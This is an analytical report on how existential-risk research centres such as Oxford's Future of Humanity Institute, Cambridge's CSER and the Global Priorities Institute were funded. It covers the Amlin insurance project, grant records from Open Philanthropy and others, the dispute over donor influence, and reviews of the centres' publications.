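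Some of the insurance work was close to FHI's own subject. The working party cited a 2010 paper by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg about very small probabilities. If a model gives a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance that the model itself is wrong may be much larger and should dominate the estimate. For example, models put the chance of a nuclear reactor meltdown at around one in a million per year, but three major accidents in 15,000 reactor-years suggest a rate about 200 times higher. The same problem affects any estimate of the chance of human extinction.

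But FHI had worked this out three years before Amlin's funding began, and had applied it to the fear that particle accelerators might destroy the planet. The clearest intellectual influence therefore ran from existential-risk research to insurance. Sandberg calls the project useful and indirectly linked to FHI's interests, but "not a natural fit". His reservation is more convincing because he was the project's senior researcher and had more reason than most to defend it.

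Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument holds only if FHI would otherwise have lost the people involved. It probably would have in 2013, when an application had failed and its reserve was depleted. By 2016 FHI could attract other money, and each month its researchers spent on insurance displaced more existential-risk research than it would have in 2013.

### Credibility and new audiences

The project reached people whom philosophers seldom meet. The ecologist Robert May and Didier Sornette, who studies financial crises, spoke at the 2014 conference. Trade publications such as Leader's Edge (2015) and Artemis covered the white paper. FHI had some earlier contact with this audience through Peter Taylor, a research associate who had started the Lighthill Risk Network in FHI's early years to bring scientific expertise to insurers.

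There is little evidence that these people later became interested in existential risk. The white paper lists all six Oxford contributors under the Oxford Martin School, and neither foreword mentions the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Artemis quoted a passage crediting research by Amlin and the School. Leader's Edge named FHI, but much of the prestige must have gone to the larger institution. FHI introduced its team to the public as experts on global catastrophic risk, so in this case it was using its existing subject as a credential for the insurance work.

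MS Amlin's *Computer models*, another article for insurers, opens with Elon Musk's fear that AI threatens humanity. It then introduces Sandberg as someone who thinks about the future of humanity, "Or more precisely, the future of insurance." The rest is about insurance and the financial crisis, so a reader would learn little about Sandberg's usual subject.

More recent evidence points the same way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, recommends that risk-modelling firms such as Moody's RMS, Verisk and CoreLogic begin to model AI catastrophes. RMS, CoreLogic and Verisk's subsidiary AIR Worldwide all had staff on the 2015 working party. This is weak evidence, since the Amlin project never asked these firms to study AI, and individual members may have become interested without changing what their employers sold. Still, if the project had created an influential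 audience for FHI's main concerns, one would expect to find it at these companies.

Credibility could also have helped FHI raise money, but Sandberg says that its funding rose substantially after the success of *Superintelligence*, which was core work. In 2015 FHI's researchers received $1.8 million in the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants, and larger gifts from Open Philanthropy followed. Funders of AI safety research had a much more obvious reason to notice a bestseller about AI than a scorecard for insurers, though the timing does not prove that the book brought in the money.

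The most plausible exception is the European Research Council's €2 million award for work on radical uncertainty. That subject is much closer to the Amlin project, and academic reviewers may have liked FHI's record of practical work with industry, though there is no direct evidence that they did.

Defenders of the Amlin project can fairly reply to Sandberg's chronology that industry money was paying for the administrator who also served as Bostrom's assistant while he finished *Superintelligence*. If that gave him more time to write, the insurance project contributed to the book that made FHI famous. But it can only have helped with the final stage, because FHI circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, more than two years before it announced the collaboration. Bostrom also had to direct the project, which must have used up some of the time he gained.

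Any funder who paid for an assistant would have helped the book just as much, so the reply is an argument for paying core staff. But academic funders seldom paid for such posts, and Amlin did in 2013.

### Human enhancement

FHI had tried a similar bargain with its first major project, ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. The project studied the ethics and social effects of human enhancement, the use of technology to improve people's abilities. FHI and Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics handled the part on cognitive enhancement. Sandberg writes that they tried to produce what the grant required while creating "a protected space" for the questions that really interested them.

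ENHANCE does seem to have sheltered FHI's other work. In 2007 FHI held a workshop on whole brain emulation, which means reproducing a particular brain in software. In 2008 it held a conference on global catastrophic risks and published a book on them. Sandberg considers the conference an important step in creating an academic community around the subject. FHI also had money from James Martin in these years, so this work cannot be credited to ENHANCE alone.

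ENHANCE was also less of a distraction than the Amlin project, because human enhancement was then one of FHI's own main interests. It did affect the institute's direction, since the ethics of enhancement was a major focus for FHI's first few years. By 2010 FHI had concluded that enhancement would probably matter much less in the near future than catastrophic risks or AI. FHI moved on while academics and the public were still very interested in enhancement, and nothing in Sandberg's history suggests that they followed FHI to those other subjects.

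One researcher, Sandberg, worked on ENHANCE at the Uehiro Centre in 2006 and 2007 before joining FHI, according to the University of Oxford Philosophy Faculty. He later wrote some of FHI's best-known work on existential risk, which was probably more valuable to a new institute than a wide readership in bioethics.

### Jobs at risk of automation

The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology reached a much larger public than either of the other projects. It began in 2011. The Martin School gave it £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, and a private donor gave another £225,000. Its task was to study long-range technological change and its effects on society. That was broad enough to include much of FHI's core mission, so the programme as a whole was not a diversion.

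Two of its researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, devised a new way to estimate how easily computers could do different jobs. They rated 702 American occupations and put 47% of US employment in the high-risk group. Sandberg calls the figure "widely cited (and misunderstood)". It measures how much existing work machines might become able to do, but many people took it as a forecast that 47% of workers would lose their jobs.

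Of the three cases, the research on automation and jobs had the best chance of bringing a general audience to existential risk, because it was about the effects of AI. But the public wanted to know about employment, and the research soon had its own programme, the Oxford Martin Programme on Technology and Employment, later called the Programme on the Future of Work. Anyone who wanted to read more would naturally have gone there.

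Again, the clearer benefit to FHI was the people it gained. The philosopher Vincent Müller joined because of the future-technology programme, and Sandberg gives him much of the credit for FHI's conferences on AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was the keynote speaker at one of these in September 2013. Sandberg also lists Osborne among the FHI staff whom the UK parliament invited to give presentations, but does not give the subjects. If Osborne spoke there about the dangers of advanced AI, that would be the clearest case in the three projects of mainstream work gaining an audience for existential risk.

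### Beyond FHI

CSER has no well-documented equivalent of the Amlin contract. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was working for both centres, thought CSER should also look for large sums that other existential-risk groups could not get, but CSER's first big applications went to academic funders. Cambridge also has a separate group, Cambridge Risk Studies, that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists beside the commercial modelling firms, so an insurer that wanted research from Cambridge had an obvious alternative to CSER.

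The argument about keeping staff should apply to any centre that faces a funding gap without a reserve fund, because it depends only on the centre otherwise losing them. The disappointing record on audiences may be more specific to FHI. The Oxford Martin School put its own name on the insurance work and gave the research on jobs a separate programme. A centre that publishes mainstream research under its own name might keep more of the attention.

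## Grant records and the dispute over donor influence

Amlin's money was only part of FHI's income, and published grant records show how it compares with the rest. They also show that the Oxford and Chicago centres came to rely on a few wealthy donors, who sometimes funded a centre through more than one organisation. Some researchers believe this dependence has limited what people in the field are willing to say.

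### FHI before 2016

Sandberg lists FHI's main sources of income up to 2016. The shares below follow from his figures.

| Source | Period | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, founding grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | 31% |
| Oxford Martin School, future-technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | 29% |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | 22% |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76 million | 18% |
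| Total | | £4.16 million | 100% |

The figures are consistent with his rounded split of 60% from the school, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. If the £760,000 excludes the £225,000 that one donor gave to the future-technology programme, private donors' share is slightly larger than Amlin's, but the split otherwise changes little.

The list leaves out three awards that Sandberg mentions elsewhere. He gives no amount for one of them, the European Union's ENHANCE money. The other two, €2 million from the European Research Council and $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, came in 2015 and were together worth about £2.6 million, slightly more than the Martin School had given since 2006. FHI must have spent most of that money later, which may be why he omits it. Counting these two awards in full would cut the school's share to 37% and Amlin's to 13%.

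The European grant shows that by 2015 FHI could win large public funding for work close to its core mission. The Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) describes a search for something better than the precautionary principle, which recommends caution until scientists have resolved their uncertainty about a danger. The three case studies were geoengineering, biotechnology with harmful and beneficial uses, and machine intelligence.

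The Future of Life Institute's money came from fewer donors. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) reports that Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy funded a grant shared by FHI and CSER, which probably makes up much of the $1.8 million. Open Philanthropy was therefore helping to fund FHI two years before making its own first large grant to FHI. Musk had also publicly endorsed *Superintelligence*, which strengthens the case that the book, not the insurance project, attracted this money.

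### Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI

Open Philanthropy recommended grants on behalf of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, supplied most of the money. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity (2016) | $115,652 |
| General support (2017) | $1,995,425 |
| Work on global catastrophic risks (2018) | $12,250,810 |
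| Research Scholars Programme, first award | $1,586,224 |
| Doctoral students (2020) | $939,263 |
| Research Scholars Programme (2021) | $3,121,861 |
| Survey of economists | $30,000 |
| Administration and operations (2021) | $400,000 |
| Total | $20,439,235 |

The £13.3 million usually given for the 2018 grant was a maximum. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), the donors committed £6 million at once and set the rest aside for recruiting staff. On a page last updated in January 2021, Open Philanthropy puts the maximum at £13.4 million over three years and the amount it had committed at $12.25 million. At about $1.30 to the pound, that commitment was worth £9.4 million, or 70% of the maximum.

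FHI could get the remainder only by hiring people, which the faculty's hiring freeze prevented from 2020. Some of the money Sandberg describes as unspent may therefore never have left the donor. Even so, the commitment was more than twice the £4.16 million in Sandberg's list, and the ceiling was about three times that amount. FHI had been spending about £1 million a year and could now plan to spend over £4 million.

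Only one of the eight grants, worth about 2% of the total, was specifically for administration, although FHI could also spend general support on it. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute*, a database entry that copies funders' descriptions, indicates that this grant went through Effective Ventures, a charity outside the university. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation* lists a further £1.5 million for offices that FHI shared with other organisations. Funders may have paid the charity to support FHI while the faculty was blocking its fundraising, but neither entry gives a reason.

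### CSER's mixture of funders

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) spent part of its first donations on applying for larger grants. It announced that two new donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, would add to Tallinn's seed money. Their gifts were to cover grant writing and fundraising, as well as workshops, lectures, publicity and building a research network. CSER also reported in the announcement that the European Research Council had ranked its proposal, "A New Science of Existential Risk", highly but rejected it in the final round.

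CSER's first large grant came in 2015. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* records a three-year award of $2.74 million, then worth about £1.8 million. The early gifts and pledges that Ó hÉigeartaigh described in 2014 came to £234,000. Even if CSER had spent all of that on fundraising, this one grant would have repaid it more than seven times over. But this calculation overstates the return on fundraising, because it leaves out the unpaid hours that CSER's founders put into applications and any centres whose bids all failed.

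Templeton World Charity Foundation's first grant ended in September 2018. The foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* records a second grant, of $1.61 million, that began 14 months later, in December 2019. It was about 40% smaller than the first, although the foundation described the earlier project as a successful pilot. The gap between the grants was longer than the six months that FHI's reserve could have covered for three researchers in 2014.

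CSER may have got through those months with help from within Cambridge. The Isaac Newton Trust's *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018) lists £668,145 over five years towards the centre's salaries, or about £134,000 a year, enough for two or three researchers at FHI's 2014 costs. The trust usually requires matching money from elsewhere, so its grants are least useful to a centre that has just lost its main grant.

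The largest Cambridge award went to a new centre rather than to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) explains that researchers at CSER and a Cambridge humanities centre developed the proposal, but that the new centre would stand alone. Business Insider's *Cambridge University is opening a £10 million centre to study the impact* puts the award at £10 million, which the Leverhulme Trust spread over ten years. CSER's staff had helped win the longest grant in the field, but the money paid for research on AI in general. Similarly, FHI's work with Amlin helped another group obtain the next round of funding.

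CSER later turned to a mission-aligned donor to fund a directorship, which project grants had not provided. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) records a $1 million grant. According to this grant summary, the institute's support over the previous year paid for a full five-year directorship, and CSER could not have recruited a director without it. The historian Matthew Connelly took up the post in July 2023, when the centre was already 11 years old.

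### GPI and Chicago

GPI depended on Open Philanthropy about as heavily as FHI did. Open Philanthropy lists six grants to it, worth $17.6 million:

| Grant to GPI | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2018 | $3,112,969 |
| 2020 | $3,298,715 |
| 2021 | $3,333,997 |
| 2022 | $2,296,001 |
| February 2023 | $2,506,291 |
| October 2023 | $3,078,461 |

All six awards were for general support, but the arrangements differed. According to Open Philanthropy, GPI planned to use the 2020 grant to hire more early-career philosophers and economists without tenure. Open Philanthropy also notes that the 2021 grant ran for four years, so the later awards overlapped with it. The last award was a pair of grants for operating costs, which Open Philanthropy paid through Oxford and Effective Ventures.

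Chicago's laboratory has received much smaller sums, one year at a time. Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago* lists $285,000 for 2023 and mentions an earlier award in June 2022. Longterm Wiki also lists $301,800 for 2024. Good Ventures lists $244,728 for 2025, with another $136,000 for the same fellowship going to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers. Four awards in four years kept the summer programme going, but none was large or long enough to pay for a permanent research group.

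Where a record gives a grant's length, its size can be compared with others year by year:

| Grant | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| FHI, Open Philanthropy (2018) | 3 years | up to £4.5 million |
| Leverhulme Centre, Leverhulme Trust (2015) | 10 years | £1 million |
| GPI, Open Philanthropy (2021) | 4 years | £600,000 |
| CSER, Templeton (2015) | 3 years | $915,000 |
| CSER, Templeton (2019) | 3 years | $535,000 |
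| CSER, Isaac Newton Trust (2018) | 5 years | £134,000 |

Mission-aligned donors gave FHI far more than anyone else had, and they paid for things that project funders avoid, such as reserves and operating costs. But their grants did not run much longer than other funders' grants. Open Philanthropy's largest grant lasted three years, the same as Templeton's and Amlin's, and the only ten-year award came from a conventional academic funder.

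### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER published *Democratising Risk*, a criticism of their own field. They argued that research on existential risk relied too heavily on a "techno-utopian approach" made up of three beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that using technology to move beyond present human limits is valuable. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome has the greatest total wellbeing, so creating more happy people counts as an improvement. Strong longtermism is the view that, in at least some decisions, effects on the distant future should matter most.

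Together these beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp criticise a definition under which humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest possible level of technology. A fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technical progress would then be classed with extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would accept this, and think it risky for a field that claims to speak for humanity to depend on such an unusual view.

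The paper discusses funding only briefly. A footnote lists the field's main donors, including Musk, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna, and the main text says that the techno-utopian view "appears to resonate with key funders", citing as evidence essays by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. This evidence shows that a major donor's adviser and many of the researchers he funded held similar views, but not that either side had influenced the other.

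Cremer made a stronger charge in an online post about the paper's reception, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. "EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of the field's researchers and donors belong to it. Cremer wrote that some reviewers, often senior scholars, had tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders, and had told her and Kemp privately that people who criticised leading figures could lose their funding. In a later essay, *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), she described the field as "funded, populated, and driven by EAs" and said she had hoped the paper would make room for other approaches.

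### The replies

Several people who controlled or advised on grants replied to the post. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, said he was sorry about the authors' experience and offered to fund detailed criticism of the movement's ideas. Another grantmaker promised such criticism would not count as "a black mark" against the authors or their institutions. A third commenter wrote that whoever had predicted trouble did not speak for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker, said EA Funds also wanted to pay for critiques.

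Donors' later grants are better evidence than promises made after publication, since no donor could be expected to announce a plan to punish critics. The Future of Life Institute, which Cremer and Kemp had named in their footnote, gave CSER its $1 million within two years. Its grant summary singled out *Climate Endgame*, a paper whose lead author was Kemp, as one of the centre's achievements. CSER also reported in spring 2024 that one of its researchers, Alexandru Marcoci, had won funding from Open Philanthropy. These cases make general retaliation against CSER unlikely, though they cannot show how Cremer or Kemp would have fared as an individual applicant.

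Fear of a donor's reaction could harm the field even if the donor would not have objected, because senior staff might talk junior colleagues out of publishing criticism. Cremer said that she and Kemp did not know whether the fears were justified, and that some colleagues had thanked them for saying what they themselves would not dare to write. Her evidence consists of private conversations with unnamed people, so outsiders cannot check how many were involved or exactly what they said. But she and Kemp worked at two of the centres concerned, so they were well placed to hear such warnings.

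Some readers instead attributed the hostility to weaknesses they saw in the paper. One complained that it covered too many topics and ignored obvious replies to its arguments. Cremer said that Ó hÉigeartaigh had called a draft polemical and advised the authors to concentrate on one section. She replied that a survey of open problems had to be broad, and that reviewers asked for much more proof than they demanded of orthodox papers. A later commenter added that Émile Torres, by then a prominent critic of longtermism, had originally been a co-author, which might also have affected how reviewers read the drafts.

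Any donor should be free to stop paying for poor research, but a donor may mistake good research for poor, because people tend to find an argument less convincing when they dislike its conclusion. One commenter suggested that having more donors would help, provided they did not defer to one another. Suppose each donor has a 30% chance of rejecting good work because it disagrees with the conclusion. With one donor, good work goes unfunded 30% of the time, but three donors who decide independently would all reject it less than 3% of the time. FHI had applied the same reasoning to insurers' models. The benefit disappears if the three donors rely on the same adviser.

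### Steering and selection

Donors can narrow the range of opinion in a field by steering research or by selecting researchers. They steer when they cause people to study or conclude something they otherwise would not have, and select when they find people who already share their views and pay them to continue. The remedies differ, because a promise not to punish critics may reduce steering but does not help a dissenter whom no donor would have funded.

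The history of the techno-utopian approach fits better with donors choosing researchers who already agreed with them than with donors changing researchers' views. Cremer and Kemp trace the approach to papers that Bostrom published from 2002, before FHI opened and long before Open Philanthropy first funded it. These donors could not have created the approach, though they may have helped it stay dominant. Open Philanthropy openly treated agreement with its views as a reason to fund FHI. Its explanation of the 2017 grant listed among FHI's strengths that its researchers had "values aligned with effective altruism".

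The same explanation contains signs that the donor was steering FHI. Open Philanthropy thought FHI had too little expertise in biosecurity and paid for it to hire Piers Millett, which met what the donor called "a key staffing need". Open Philanthropy also worried that FHI knew too little about machine learning and was pleased that some recent recruits had a background in it. The largest parts of the 2018 grant similarly paid for a training programme, biosecurity research and work on AI governance.

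Sandberg nevertheless remembers this money as unrestricted, and says it left FHI free to expand its research as it thought best. Both descriptions may be fair, because a restriction causes little trouble if it limits the money to work the researchers already wanted to do, and FHI had been discussing AI and engineered pandemics for years. The conditions would have mattered more to someone at FHI who wanted to study a risk the donor had not chosen.

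Calls for proposals let donors steer research more directly, because the donor chooses the subject before anyone applies. Open Philanthropy described its 2023 award to Chicago as support for a fellowship on reducing existential risks. The 2025 award went to the same fellowship but came through a call for work on "risks from transformative AI", and its description listed AI first among the students' topics. Marcoci's funding also came through a call, for tests of how well AI agents perform real-world tasks. Neither record shows whether anyone changed subject to qualify. Interest in AI was growing widely in these years, so students might have chosen it without encouragement.

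Researchers faced a similar choice when academic funders wanted conventional topics. Bostrom complained that seeking academic grants scattered FHI's work, while critics of mission-aligned donors say they make the field too uniform. A centre with several kinds of funder has some protection from both problems. CSER came closest to this mix, with money from Templeton, a Cambridge trust and mission-aligned donors, but by Cremer's account its staff also worried about offending funders.

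### GPI's broader agenda

A public exchange in 2024 shows how easily outsiders can misread grant records. GPI had published a new research agenda that added psychology and questions about AI and the philosophy of mind. A reader asked how this broader programme fitted an apparently shrinking budget. Open Philanthropy had listed a grant of about $3 million roughly every six months between August 2022 and October 2023, but none since. GPI had also not run its fellowship for doctoral students that year, and seemed to have paused hiring postdocs.

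Eva Vivalt, an economist and GPI's departing director, agreed that money was harder to get than before and that this called for some adjustment, but said the reader had drawn the wrong conclusion from the list. GPI had other funders, its grants could pay for work many years ahead, and the dates on Open Philanthropy's website did not match when GPI applied for money or received it. The fellowship had stopped mainly because it took so much of the researchers' time. The reader accepted the correction and apologised.

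The four-year grant from 2021 would still have been running in 2024, which supports Vivalt's point about timing. She had an interest in reassuring people about the institute, but she was resigning for personal reasons and volunteered that funding had tightened. GPI closed the following year, but that does not show she was wrong about why its agenda had changed.

Vivalt attributed the broader agenda to new staff and to GPI's growing network of researchers at other universities. GPI had appointed a few people in AI and psychology, who had helped write the agenda. If that is right, no donor had to ask for the new topics. Donors could still have influenced the choice of topics indirectly by paying for the posts, but Vivalt does not say who paid for them.

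### Donors after the FTX collapse

For most of 2022 the field seemed likely to gain a second very large donor. The FTX Future Fund opened that February with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and planned to give away at least $100 million within the year. FTX went bankrupt in November, the fund's staff resigned, and many applicants never received the money the fund had promised them. The fund would have added less independence than another donor of its size might have, because its head, Beckstead, had investigated grants to both FHI and GPI for Open Philanthropy.

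None of the grants to the university centres listed above came from the fund, so any harm to the centres was probably indirect. Projects that had lost FTX money turned to the remaining donors, which increased competition for the same grants. The centres' income did not fall immediately. Open Philanthropy gave GPI $5.6 million in 2023, more than in any earlier year, and CSER received its $1 million from the Future of Life Institute. FHI could hardly have used FTX's money anyway because of the faculty's freeze.

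The largest donor, Open Philanthropy, has since tried to bring in others. In November 2025 it announced that it was changing its name to Coefficient Giving and would put more effort into helping other funders (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that outside donors had given more than $300 million on Coefficient's recommendation over the previous two years, mostly to global health. These new donors do little for an existential-risk centre unless they share its interests.

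Coefficient Giving's access to money from Good Ventures, its original funder, may also be less certain than it was. A commenter in *lukeprog's quick takes*, an online discussion, wrote that Good Ventures had once approved almost every grant Open Philanthropy recommended, but that trust between them had since "broken down somewhat". If this one person's view of a private relationship is accurate, a centre now has to satisfy Good Ventures as well as Coefficient Giving, whose approval used to be enough.

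People who have grown rich from AI companies are the most obvious new source of money, and some of their wealth may already reach Cambridge. Tallinn, who provided CSER's first funding, was also an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. However, none of the awards in these records came from an AI company, and FHI and GPI have closed, so they cannot benefit from any new ones. A centre that accepted such money would have to assess the dangers of the technology its funding came from. In the anthology version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) objected that the dominant approach already suits the interests of elites who are themselves adding to existential risk.

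## Publication records and outside reviews of the centres' output

### FHI's early papers

FHI published a great deal when its staff felt most constrained by grants. According to Sandberg, it produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007, and had another 32 journal papers in preparation. If Bostrom and his three salaried researchers had written all the finished work, each would have completed more than one piece a month, so the count probably includes short articles and work by associates whom FHI did not employ.

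Sandberg concedes that researchers may have done a fair amount of this work to satisfy grants, but adds that FHI also published many widely cited pieces in its core fields. He doesn't say how many of the 88 publications belong to each group.

A centre can publish many papers while drifting from its core mission, because established subjects are often easier to publish on. They have their own journals, and reviewers already know the terms. Suppose a researcher can write four papers a year on the ethics of human enhancement but only two on existential risk. If she moves half her time from existential risk to enhancement, her total rises from two papers to three, while her work on existential risk falls by half. Project funders also expect papers as proof that they got what they paid for, so a centre that depends on project grants has another reason to produce them.

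A full list of titles might not show how far FHI drifted, because a paper written for ENHANCE could have satisfied both the European Union and the paper's author.

Counting also gives equal weight to papers of very different value, whether or not their arguments are right. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom published a paper on the "anthropic shadow", the idea that the historical record understates some dangers because nobody survives the worst disasters to study them. Sandberg lists it among FHI's important contributions. Teruji Thomas, a researcher at GPI, later disputed the idea in a working paper, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*.

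### GPI's search for academic prestige

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) tried to interest other academics in its core subject without first winning them over with work on something else. Its final publication list gives some idea of how well this worked. The tally below covers 161 papers, counts repeated entries once, and leaves out books and anything listed under animal welfare or effective giving. "Leading" journals are only the five most prestigious general journals in economics and six journals in philosophy (*Noûs*, *Mind*, *Ethics*, *The Journal of Philosophy*, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* and *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*).

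| Subject | Papers | In a leading journal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics of the long-term future, existential risk and population | 40 | 7 |
| Decision theory and moral uncertainty | 27 | 9 |
| Normative economics and population | 19 | 3 |
| Risks and opportunities from AI | 18 | 0 |
| Digital minds and the psychology of AI | 16 | 0 |
| Philanthropy, evidence and policy-making | 15 | 1 |
| Catastrophic risk, in economics and psychology | 11 | 0 |
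| Political philosophy, philosophy of mind and moral psychology | 15 | 2 |
| Total | 161 | 22 |

About one paper in seven appeared in a leading journal, but for decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, the rate was one in three. Several of GPI's papers are about whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh a smaller benefit that is certain. The answer matters for existential risk because a donor may be able to reduce the chance of extinction only very slightly. Philosophers were already interested in the general problem, so GPI could publish on part of its core mission in journals with a ready audience.

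This is good evidence that a centre can earn academic prestige without leaving its core mission. But GPI had large general-support grants for most of its life, and its core mission was broader than existential risk. Judging by their titles, only 11 of the 40 papers in the first row are mainly about extinction or another catastrophe. Adding the rows on AI risk and catastrophic risk brings that count to 40, a quarter of all the papers. A centre founded to study engineered pandemics would have fewer leading philosophy journals in which to publish work on its main subject.

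Only two of the 22 papers in leading journals have "existential risk" in their titles. David Thorstad, a member of GPI's staff, wrote both, and in both he criticises common arguments for giving the subject priority. One is *High Risk, Low Reward: A Challenge to the Astronomical Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*. GPI's dependence on a mission-aligned donor did not stop him from criticising an argument that matters a great deal to such donors. This counts against the strongest form of the worry that Cremer and Kemp raised, though it cannot show whether other researchers held back.

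### Who wrote GPI's papers

GPI's list also includes work by affiliates at other universities and by outsiders who contributed to its working paper series. GPI staff wrote or co-wrote 116 of the 161 papers, including 84 of the 101 in philosophy but only 15 of the 43 in economics. Affiliates or outsiders wrote all four papers in leading economics journals.

This fits what Vivalt said when the Global Priorities Institute (2024) released new research agendas. She described GPI's own economics and psychology groups as "stubs" and said that most of the work GPI supported in those fields, mainly through ideas, meetings and discussion, happened elsewhere. She argued that this was the right strategy because universities want a varied faculty, so they tend not to gather many specialists in one subject, and because postdocs eventually take jobs at other institutions. She saw the spread of the research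 as a sign that the field had matured.

Vivalt may well be right, but an affiliate with a secure post elsewhere might have written the same paper without GPI. The economics papers are therefore weak evidence of what GPI's grants paid for. The philosophy papers are better evidence because GPI employed most of their authors.

GPI's psychology papers show how much a centre's choice of topics can depend on one appointment. Lucius Caviola wrote or co-wrote every psychology paper on GPI's list. If GPI had been unable to pay for his post, a reader of the list might have concluded that the centre had no interest in psychology.

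Academic publishing is also slow compared with the length of grants. When GPI closed in 2025, it still listed two papers from 2019 as working papers, after enough time for two consecutive three-year grants.

### CSER's range of topics

CSER's publications cover more subjects than GPI's. In 2018 Ó hÉigeartaigh listed 14 recent papers by CSER researchers that an outside reviewer had missed. Four were about biodiversity or the environment, and four were about AI or intelligence, including the evolution of the brain. The rest dealt with global catastrophic risks in general (two), the governance of disasters and other international risks (two), biosecurity (one) and methods of combining experts' judgements (one). The reviewer was interested mainly in AI, so this list underrepresents CSER's work on AI.

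One of the papers, on waterbird conservation, appeared in *Nature*, one of the most prestigious journals, but its readers would have had little reason to start thinking about human extinction. CSER does treat biodiversity loss as a possible global danger, so the paper did not necessarily depart from the centre's core mission.

Matthijs Maas, a CSER researcher, suggested one reason for the variety. A reader had guessed that CSER's most valuable work was worth at least 100 times as much as its least valuable, and asked whether donors could pay for only some of it. Maas answered that they could and often did. He said institutions making large academic grants often choose a particular theme or risk rather than existential risk in general, and want to be sure their money goes only to that work.

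If several funders each choose a different risk, a centre can end up with a scattered programme that none of them intended. Bostrom had made a similar complaint about FHI. But Maas was answering a practical question about donations, and he did not say that CSER had changed its research to suit anyone. CSER also intended from the beginning to study many risks, and Cambridge has strong conservation scientists who could contribute. Ó hÉigeartaigh's list does not include the funder of each paper, so readers cannot use it to tell these explanations apart.

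### Reviews for donors

From 2016 to 2021 a donor writing under the name Larks published a yearly review of AI safety research to help other donors decide where to give. Larks read a large number of papers and compared each organisation's output with its budget. These reviews come closer than any paper count to assessing whether the centres spent their money well, but they cover little of the work on pandemics, nuclear war and climate change that made up much of what FHI and CSER did.

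In the early reviews, Larks disclosed a past internship at one of the organisations under review, an unsuccessful or abandoned job application to FHI, and friends at several others. By 2021, Larks was telling readers to assume a conflict of interest in every case, because there were so many and some were confidential.

Larks generally thought well of FHI. In 2016, when FHI spent about £1.1 million, Larks chose it as one of the main recipients of a personal donation. FHI asked to be left out of the 2017 review. In 2018 Larks praised several of its papers but thought the case for donating had weakened, because FHI seemed to lack suitable people more than money. This matches Sandberg's memory of the applicants in those years. In 2021 FHI could not share its finances because the university had stopped it from raising funds, but Larks still praised some of its new papers. Papers can keep appearing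 for years after a centre stops hiring, so a centre that is publishing well may still have a serious problem.

CSER did worse at first. In December 2016, four years after its founding, Larks found no published research on its website and called this disappointing. CSER said that several papers were in peer review. The next two reviews had more research to cover, but in 2018 Larks worried that the "eclectic" choice of topics might make CSER less effective.

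Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that CSER's first postdoc had started only in autumn 2015 and most of the others in mid-2016. They finished their first papers during 2017, and most of these then went to journals for review. He had also spent much of his time setting up the Leverhulme Centre. He expected 2018 to give a fairer idea of CSER's normal output, and 2019 to be better still.

His dates show how poorly a three-year grant can suit a new centre. Most of the postdocs arrived when CSER's first Templeton grant had been running for most of a year, and much of their work was published only as the grant ran out in 2018. A funder deciding on a renewal in 2017 would have had few published results to judge. Larks recognised that judging organisations by past output favours older ones, and thought that people who knew a new organisation well should provide more of its early funding. That is sensible advice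 for donors, but it leaves a young centre dependent on the few rich people who already know it.

The reviews also discouraged large reserves. In 2018 Larks wrote that a year's spending in reserve should give an organisation plenty of time to raise more, and that bigger reserves would make it less answerable to donors. A commenter objected that an organisation with exactly a year's money and one annual appeal would come close to bankruptcy every year. Larks accepted that 18 months might be a better standard. Even under the one-year standard, FHI could have held far larger reserves than it had in 2014.

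### Citations

The 2020 review reported Riedel and Deibel's count of citations to AI safety research from 2016 to 2020. For non-technical work (strategy, forecasting and governance), FHI came first by a wide margin, followed by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and then CSER. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American organisation outside any university, spent about $250,000 in 2019. CSER spent roughly four times as much, £854,000, in 2019–20.

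The comparison makes the smaller organisation look better than it should, because Larks estimated that less than half of CSER's budget went on AI in 2017. Universities also train researchers whose later work may be credited to another institution. Even so, the figures provide no evidence that CSER's university setting made its AI research unusually good value.

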